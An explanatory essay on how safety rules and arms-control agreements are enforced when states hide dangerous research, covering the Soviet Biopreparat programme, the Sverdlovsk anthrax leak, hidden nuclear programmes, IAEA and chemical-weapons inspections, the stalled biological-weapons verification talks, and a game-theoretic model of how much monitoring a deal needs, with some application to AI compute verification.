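# Enforcing safety rules on dangerous research when some countries keep their work hidden

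## Why does a safety rule lose force where research is hidden?

Some research can harm people far from the laboratory. An altered virus can escape or become a weapon, work on nuclear fuel can produce a bomb, and advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. Governments respond with domestic rules, such as licences and funding bans, and with arms control agreements, in which states limit weapons or the work that leads to them. One such agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and bars its members from developing or stockpiling germs and toxins without a peaceful justification.

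A rule of either sort depends on somebody noticing when a laboratory or a government breaks it. States range from open ones, where outsiders can learn much about research from the press, courts, publications and leaks, to closed ones, where they can learn little. A state that hides research or production from other states, usually in breach of a rule it has accepted, is running a covert programme.

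### How an open state enforces a rule

American rules on biology research show the usual ways to enforce a safety rule. Gain-of-function research alters a disease-causing agent, for instance so that it spreads more easily or infects new species. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from paying for the most dangerous work of this kind. A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls under the ban, and an officer at the scientist's institution certifies the application under penalty of law. An independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no danger" statements each year. If a permitted project turns dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Both scientist and institution can lose their federal life-science funding for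 up to five years for failing to recognise and report the problem.

The policy has a large gap, since stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which thinks the ban is so broad that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. But foreign governments can read the rule and follow the debate over it, and the review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

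Where research is open, others besides funders help enforce a safety rule. Scientists publish to get credit, and their papers reveal their methods, collaborators and sources of money. Journal editors can hold back a manuscript that describes forbidden work. Courts can demand documents and punish false statements. Reporters look for what officials leave out, and an employee who sees a violation can report it to a regulator or a newspaper with some hope of legal protection.

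A closed state may also have funders and courts, and it may police its own scientists very strictly, but nobody there can report against the government and be heard abroad. The rule then holds only as long as the government wants it to, and if the government is paying for the forbidden work, the people who know have strong reasons to keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore includes ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state among its options for checking an agreement. Foreign funders also have little influence. The American policy bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", but the host government can still pay for it.

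Open states hide research as well. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had developed. A CIA contractor planned to rebuild and test a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs, and a Pentagon agency worked on a mock germ-weapons plant made from off-the-shelf equipment. Tucker points out in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the United States had left all three projects out of its annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it had held up those declarations as a model for others. The US government said the purpose was defensive. Some legal scholars replied that the treaty bans such bomblets whatever the purpose.

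Tucker thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had run the same projects in secret. He describes a "security dilemma" in biology. States can't easily judge a rival's intentions, so they react to its capabilities, and secret defensive work looks like preparation for attack. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect in AI. The leading companies hold models stronger than any they have released, so a foreign government can't tell how far American research has got, even by studying every American product. Each side therefore suspects the other, although the American projects were front-page news.

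### Visible countries and visible technologies

How much outsiders can see also depends on the technology. A large nuclear reactor needs a big building and a way to shed heat, and satellites can photograph it even in the most secretive country. Long-range missiles also became easy to watch. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), by the 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges, while civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres that looked quite different. American satellites could tell the two apart without Soviet help.

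A small laboratory can escape notice even in a very open country. In late 2022, local code-enforcement staff, who usually deal with matters such as building violations, came across an unlicensed biological laboratory in Reedley, California. Items from it later went to Las Vegas, where slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management record a move between two addresses in late 2023. The FBI alerted local counter-terrorism staff only in January 2026. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) treats the two sites as evidence of weak oversight. *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (Mid Valley Times, 2026) reports that the conviction came in May 2026, more than three years after the discovery, and was for fraud. The long delay is more troubling because the operator was private and lacked the resources of a state.

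Seeing a building does not settle what goes on inside it. Most technology is dual use, meaning that it has both permitted civilian uses and forbidden or military ones. Vaynman and Volpe use the word "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell these uses apart. It depends on:

- physical features, such as size and shape;
- how far military and civilian development share equipment and methods;
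- where and how a state deploys the finished product;
- how quickly a state could convert the civilian version.

A warship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, and disguising one as the other makes it perform worse. Many military drones, however, look just like civilian ones. Military and civilian biotechnology are even harder to tell apart, partly because the agents are microscopic. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. The worst case for an outside observer is a technology of this kind in a closed state, as with the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

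AI falls somewhere in between. Developers create a large model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on huge amounts of data. Training runs take place in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips with their own power supply and cooling. Compute is the amount of computing work used to train or run a system, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the performance of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

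An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, though a training run might get only 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100-equivalents would need about 116 days for a run of 10^26 operations. That many chips are hard to hide, and Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event". But the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and nobody can tell which from a photograph of the data centre's roof. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

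### Why a state that prefers restraint may proceed

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of research. Each cell in the table shows the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best when both hold back, because neither then faces the danger. A state that proceeds alone gains a lead over its rival but risks a disaster. A state that holds back alone does worst, because it falls behind and still faces a possible disaster from its rival's work. A therefore wants to do whatever B does, and will hold back if it can see B holding back.

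Now suppose A cannot see what B is doing. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B is holding back. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the odds at fifty-fifty will proceed, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint, and B may reason the same way about A. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because restraining only themselves could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

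Better information can change the decision. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the two ways states get it. Unilateral monitoring means watching another state without its help, through satellites, intercepted communications, spies and public records. Cooperative monitoring needs the watched state's consent and includes declarations, visiting inspectors and installed instruments. When these checks are used to show whether a state is keeping an agreement, they are usually called verification.

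Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is complying, and A's monitoring would catch a covert programme with probability *d*. If A finds nothing, its estimate rises to 1/(2 − *d*). If B is an open state, *d* might be 0.8, and the estimate rises to 83 per cent, enough for A to hold back. If B is a closed state, *d* might be 0.1, and the estimate rises to only 53 per cent, so A proceeds. B may have been complying all along, but A cannot easily distinguish a closed state that complies from one that hides its violations well.

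The result depends on the payoffs. If proceeding alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each state would do better by proceeding whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Seeing the rival hold back would then only make proceeding more tempting. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to join a monitoring scheme. The two sides would need penalties, or a long relationship in which each can answer the other's violations, and both remedies also depend on detection.

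Monitors also make mistakes. They can miss a violation, or they can raise a false alarm by taking an innocent activity for a violation. The calculation above and Coe and Vaynman's formal model both leave out false alarms, which matter a good deal in practice. If one state in ten cheats, and a monitoring system flags 90 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of innocent states, then among 100 states it will flag nine cheats and nine innocent states, so half of its alarms will be false.

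Negotiators faced this problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley interprets both figures as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

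Hidden AI work could be harder to catch than these examples suggest, because a state that cheats can also act to weaken the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks.

### Three responses and the information they need

Deterrence discourages an act by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. The threat might be sanctions or preventive sabotage, meaning a cyberattack, covert action or military strike that disables a rival's project before it succeeds. Whoever makes the threat must be able to identify violators early enough to act. If secrecy cuts the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.1, the threatened penalty must be eight times as large to keep the expected penalty the same.

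Inspection relies on countries cooperating with monitoring under an agreement. Inspectors need access and some idea of where to look, so a strong agreement may allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party finds suspicious. But access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an enemy, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For AI, most of this is still at the planning stage. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but a channel by itself gives neither side a way to check what the other tells it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine methods that could allow such checks and find them at varying stages of maturity.

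Public alarm is a different approach, in which scientists, companies or governments warn openly that a line of research is too dangerous, hoping that others will decide against it for their own sake. This requires much less knowledge of the rival. The people giving the warning need good evidence of the danger, and that evidence has to reach and convince researchers and officials in the closed state. If they do hold back, outsiders may have no way of knowing.

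## How have secret weapons programmes been found out?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking it could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry, and used it to build the largest known biological weapons programme. Western governments had little idea of its size until a scientist defected in 1989.

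### A weapons programme inside a medicine industry

Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people at research institutes, design offices, pilot plants and factories. In the late 1950s, before the agency existed, Soviet planners had started building microbiological factories that would make civilian products in peacetime and switch to military agents in a war. Biopreparat took over two of these factories in 1974. By 1988 it ran about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines.

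One of these plants would have looked like a medicine factory in a satellite photograph, and it did make medicine. The civilian work also gave officials a harmless reason to buy equipment, hire microbiologists and deal with Western drug companies. The armed forces also had their own biological institutes, and the Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme aimed at crops and livestock. Estimates of the total staff go up to 65,000.

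The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969. Soviet officials doubted this and cited their doubts as a reason to expand their own programme. Neither country inspected the other, so Soviet officials had no good way to check even if they wanted to.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was off limits to most foreigners and home to Compound 19, a military microbiology site. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports at least 68 deaths.

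In October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, with links to Soviet emigrants, briefly reported a germ accident and said thousands had died. American intelligence heard from an emigrant that 40 to 60 people had died. The CIA wrote that month that it had too little evidence to blame a weapons agent. After more details reached the same newspaper in early 1980, American analysts looked more closely at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The United States had held part of the evidence for most of a year without recognising it.

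Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead patients. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence, but it did not convince him. Most of the sources were second-hand. American analysts believed the early victims had inhaled anthrax and later ones had eaten infected meat, but Meselson saw no reports of the intestinal illness that such meat should have caused. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk on a fellowship said he had noticed nothing unusual.

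The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin, "yellow rain", in South-East Asia, but investigators, including Meselson, found no support for the accusation. Wampler and Blanton think this probably made Meselson more sceptical of the American claim about Sverdlovsk. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States and called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account.

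Meselson later established that he had been wrong. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992, as leader of newly independent Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was correct. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. Preserved autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax, and the team worked out where people had been at the time of the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further out along the same line, and the wind shortly before the outbreak had blown in that direction. Maintenance staff at the plant had failed to replace a filter.

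American analysts had correctly identified the source but wrongly blamed infected meat for some of the deaths. Deaths had continued for almost two months, and the analysts thought inhaled anthrax always caused symptoms within days. Older studies that researchers rediscovered in the 1990s indicated that symptoms could take weeks to appear, so a single release explained all the deaths.

Even after the maps and Yeltsin's admission, experts disagreed about how much anthrax had been released. Meselson estimated that the amount was very small, so the site could have been doing defensive research of a kind the treaty allows. American weapons veterans thought it must have been far larger, which would point to production. A Soviet official who defected in 1992 agreed with the Americans and described the work at Compound 19 as industrial. The physical evidence proved that the anthrax came from a military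 site, but only an insider's account established what the site was for. In 1998 a senior Russian general was still denying the whole story.

The programme continued after it was exposed. Soviet officials moved the anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, and American officials learned the full extent of the plant there only when they visited in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent. Yeltsin said he too had believed the Sverdlovsk work was over, when it had moved to another region. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he said in a May 1992 interview, and complained that his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him.

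### Two defectors and a series of visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave Western governments their first substantial account of the agency and its purpose. Margaret Thatcher and President Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to admit foreign experts, and a British and American team toured four sites in January 1991.

Before the visitors arrived, staff had scrubbed and sterilised the production tanks and stripped laboratories of their equipment. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors saw enough to stay suspicious, but the clean tanks did not prove much either way.

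Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy director of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and added much to it, and it became clear that American accusations during the 1980s had understated the programme. He is also the main source for some unconfirmed claims, and historians have challenged parts of his account of earlier decades.

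In April 1992 Yeltsin banned further offensive work. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that promised visitors access to whole facilities, with the right to take samples, question staff and record what they saw. Visitors in 1993 and 1994 found reinforced buildings for large-scale production and stricter containment than the current work could explain. Then the arrangement broke down. Foreign inspectors never got into the military's own biological institutes, and in 2021 the US government still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

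A closed state can keep a secret shared by thousands of people when travel abroad is a privilege and talking to foreigners is a crime. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees throughout the fifteen years before Pasechnik left, only one person talked to real effect in 450,000 person-years of work. The true figure is less extreme, because the agency started smaller and most employees knew only their own part of the work.

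### How long nuclear programmes stayed hidden

Nuclear programmes should be easier to find, because they need large plants and unusual equipment. The table lists seven secret efforts in five countries. The delay is the time from the start of the hidden work until it was first exposed publicly or foreigners first had solid evidence of it.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | What gave it away | Delay |
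|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, bombs | 1974 | 1977, admitted 1993 | A Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari; the president confessed years later | 3 years to suspicion, 19 to admission |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group named the site at Natanz | 17 years |
| North Korea, plutonium separation | about 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors' samples did not match the official declaration | about 3 years |
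| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | Western spies inside a smuggling network; seizure of a ship carrying parts | 8 years |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | about 1997 | 2002 | American intelligence on foreign purchases | about 5 years |
| Syria, reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building | about 6 years |
| Iran, second enrichment plant (Fordow) | about 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | about 3 years |

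The typical delay is five or six years, depending on the date used for South Africa. The starting dates are approximate, and some come from the governments that hid the programmes. Public exposure can come well after discovery. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched Fordow for several years before announcing it.

Satellites helped in several of these cases but rarely settled them. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building in satellite images, but Syria had disguised its shape, and only the interior photographs showed that it was a reactor. Purchases revealed more. Libya, Iran and North Korea all bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so intelligence agencies that infiltrated the network learned about several customers at once. The cases are therefore not independent of one another. A state that could make all its own equipment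 would have been much harder to catch.

International inspectors uncovered only one of the seven programmes through their own measurements. North Korea told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once. They took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis pointed to several rounds of separation. They could take those samples because North Korea had let them into the right building. Iran, Libya and Syria also belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had inspectors, but the inspectors were checking other sites. South Africa did not join until 1991, after it had dismantled its bombs, so its secret programme did not violate the treaty.

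A bigger problem is that the table can only include programmes that somebody found. Suppose that 200 secret programmes begin in the same year. Half are careless, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of exposing each of them in any year. The other half are careful, and the chance is 2 per cent. After ten years, outsiders will have found about 89 of the careless programmes and 18 of the careful ones. Anyone who studies the 107 known cases will conclude that most secret programmes are careless, but 82 of the 93 still hidden are careful.

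The real proportions are unknown. The number of undiscovered nuclear programmes is probably small, since a country that built a bomb would have reasons to test it or let its enemies know. A biological programme has no equivalent stage at which a country would be likely to reveal it. South Africa also dismantled its bombs before admitting to them, and a government that abandoned its programme at an earlier stage and never admitted to it would not appear in the table.

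### Why nuclear inspectors get so far inside

Nuclear, chemical and biological technology all have civilian uses that look much like the military ones, yet their inspection systems are very different. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difference depends on more than distinguishability, which is how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones. They add a second variable, integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to get close to learn anything, and when integration is high, getting close also reveals a lot they didn't come for, including military weaknesses and trade secrets.

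Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards civilian power. A senior American official wrote in 1967 that what went on inside a nuclear facility was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". But foreign inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or ordinary factories, because nuclear plants have few uses and tend to stand apart from other industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology, and they could see an advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb.

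The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out these inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member without nuclear weapons must accept them. A standard agreement works much like an audit. The country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The goal is to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How fast the inspectors need to notice depends on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon:

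- one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium;
- three months for plutonium that is still inside spent fuel;
- one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Even honest book-keeping can be too imprecise to meet these targets. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore relies on cameras and continuous monitoring at such plants as well as accounts.

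The audit also covers only what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment effort, some of it close to buildings they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to collect particles, which may remain long after someone has cleaned a room.

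In 2004, South Korea's first report under the protocol disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in experiments four years earlier. The government said it had not known about them. The amounts were tiny, but the case shows that researchers in an open state can also keep nuclear work from inspectors for years.

The IAEA checks materials and production, and under the Additional Protocol it also covers some research. It relies mostly on the state's own reports for that research, and inspectors have no general right to read laboratory notebooks. They largely cannot check warhead design work that involves no nuclear material. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and Syria had not adopted it when it built its reactor.

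### The chemical compromise

Chemical weapons are a mixed case in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. Armies keep them in specialised units with narrow tasks, so inspecting a chemical weapons depot reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. But the civilian chemical industry supplies almost every other industry, so chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1993.

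The convention set up a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under its supervision, and the last declared stocks were gone by 2023. The organisation also inspects ordinary chemical plants. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The strictest rules apply to those with almost no peaceful use.

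The inspectors' equipment reflects the compromise with industry. Mathews (2002), in *The OPCW at five*, describes "blinded" instruments, which show only whether a chemical relevant to the convention is present, without revealing the rest of a company's chemistry. These instruments can recognise only chemicals in their database. Mathews called it a serious gap that the OPCW still had no reference data for most chemicals in the listed families.

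Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The organisation's executive council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover equipment, shut down computers and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors may enter. It can also keep them outside the requested perimeter for up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after they reach the country. That would be too little time to hide a stockpile or a large production plant, but staff at a small laboratory could clean up much of the evidence.

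No member has asked for a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. Governments may fear that an unsuccessful search would clear a guilty state, or that they would be inspected next. With no cases to study, nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to cheat.

The convention lets a state make up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for medical, protective and research purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medicine or research need not declare itself. Routine inspections therefore mainly check stocks and production, and the early study of a new chemical agent can take place well below the declaration threshold.

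### A biological treaty without inspectors

Military biotechnology is hard to distinguish from civilian biotechnology, and the technology is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and states have the most to lose by showing it. They also place cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology there. Inspectors cannot usefully count biological material, because microbes grow. A missing kilogram of plutonium is hard to replace, but a state could destroy its whole stock of microbes in front of witnesses and regrow it from a frozen sample.

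Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks since the late 1980s. Nobody checks the declarations, and many countries do not send them. The treaty bans the development and production of weapons but does not mention research, so countries can argue about when a study becomes a violation. No international body routinely checks research, materials or production.

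Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in the summer of 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few had expected it to reject the format of the talks as well, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. The final negotiating session ended in the early hours of 18 August without agreement on a report of the session.

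Rissanen's *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002) suggests that American objections were only one obstacle to agreement on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had resisted the chairman's compromise text earlier in 2001. After the United States rejected it, they were among the countries most eager to resume negotiations, perhaps because an agreement was now unlikely. At a review conference that November, the American under secretary John Bolton accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Sudan and Syria of running secret biological weapons programmes. The conference collapsed on its last day. American searches of Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no active biological weapons programme.

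Members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include verification, and it decides by consensus, so one country can block the result. According to CBW Events' daily account, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft report, at least informally, by the end of August 2026. The remainder included some of the hardest questions, including how far the new bodies would themselves need consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports deep disagreement about export controls. Some countries want easier access to biological technology for peaceful use, and others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

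The draft would do little more on verification than create another working group to discuss possible arrangements. In August delegates were still arguing about whether any of these could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about this, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

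The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The convention has 189 members. The group's report goes to a review conference in 2027, and the next conference is not due until 2032. So even if the group reaches full agreement, the convention will probably go several more years without inspectors.

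Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events, gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. He may be right, but the convention has no inspectors, which makes it hard to know how far the weapons have spread.

### How much does technology explain?

The best support for Vaynman and Volpe's theory comes from cases where the rivals stayed the same and the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Military and space rockets still used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different from above, so the Americans dropped the demand and the two sides agreed on limits.

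Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control by treaty. Early ones had few uses and were easy to identify, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and satellites had become important to ordinary military operations. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations alone can't explain the failure, because the two countries signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

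The evidence is weaker for the three inspection systems, because politics explains some of the same facts. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept the full inspections that it requires of other members. The superpowers wanted those inspections and pressed or paid other countries to agree. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such bargaining mattered, but argue that it could succeed only because nuclear inspections revealed so little. The Biological Weapons Convention also conflicts with their theory, which predicts that states will fail to agree on this kind of technology. They treat it as a flawed exception. A simpler explanation is that states gave up very little by signing a treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union was prepared to hide anything it would otherwise have had to give up.

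They also expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and think that agreements to limit military AI will face insurmountable problems. That forecast is about the uses of AI systems, and may not hold for limits on the large data centres where companies train them. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest rules about what states do, because others can observe an attack more easily than a capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already takes this approach to biology by banning the use of germ weapons but not their possession. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better than the convention, and Guthrie thinks the protocol would be the obvious choice. But a ban on use applies only when somebody attacks, so it would not have covered the plant in Sverdlovsk, where an accident killed people in the plant's own country.

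## Why do states refuse inspections that would prove they comply?

Governments have often refused inspections that could have shown they were complying. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a formal model of the trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, a deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating likely to be caught, but not so much access that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

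Suppose state B could arm itself in secret and state A wants to prevent it. The two are also bargaining over something both want, such as territory or influence, and in each period A offers B a share. If B succeeds in arming, it can demand a larger share from then on. A can respond at any time with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, but each of these would also hurt A. Alternatively, they can make a deal in which B does not arm and A gives B a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, A withdraws the extra share.

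In the model, B keeps inspectors out when there is no deal because whatever they learned would help A in a conflict. B is not trying to hide that it is arming, since A already knows that B will arm if nothing stops it.

### How much detection a deal needs

B will keep the deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ (delta) is the weight B gives to the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit next period counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now.
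- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A notices a period of secret work that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by making a deal. It is the most A can offer B as a reward.
- k is the cost to B of one period of secret work.
- W is what B's future is worth once it has armed.
- V is what B's future is worth if the deal collapses before it has armed.

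The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. B loses the reward if its work succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if the work fails and A catches B. The right side is B's expected gain, which is the chance of moving from V to W, minus the cost of trying.

With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 0.5, V = 3 and W = 7, the right side is −0.1 + 0.09 × 4, or 0.26. The left side is 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.045 + 0.405τ. B will comply if τ is at least 0.215/0.405, or about 0.53 per period. If W is 8, the right side rises to 0.35 and τ must be at least about 0.75.

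A's unilateral monitoring would have a 0.6 chance per period of catching secret work in an open state, compared with 0.3 in a closed state.

| Value of being armed (W) | Detection needed (τ) | Open state (0.6) | Closed state (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | No inspectors needed | Inspectors needed |
| 8 | 0.75 | Inspectors needed | Inspectors needed |

A more valuable weapon can thus make inspectors necessary even in an open state. Technical skill matters even more in this example. If W stays at 7 but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the required chance of detection rises from 0.53 to 0.97, because B is more likely to finish before A can react. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb changes much less.

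In the model, if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and detection would never need to be certain. This result assumes that periods are short and that B is unlikely to succeed in any one of them. If B had a one-in-ten chance of success per period, as in the example, even certain detection would not deter it once W passed about 9.1. Monitoring may therefore fail to deter research that could produce a decisive result in a single step, even if the monitoring reveals no secrets.

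### How much access a deal can survive

Let X be what A could get from a conflict after its inspectors have been inside B. Coe and Vaynman's security condition is:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two states have to share. Each period is worth 1, and when δ is 0.9, all periods together are worth 10. On the left, the 1 is the current period, which they have already divided. δX is what A could get by attacking or out-arming B next period, using what it has learned. The rest of the left side is what B could get by throwing the inspectors out and trying to arm. If the left side is more than 10, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

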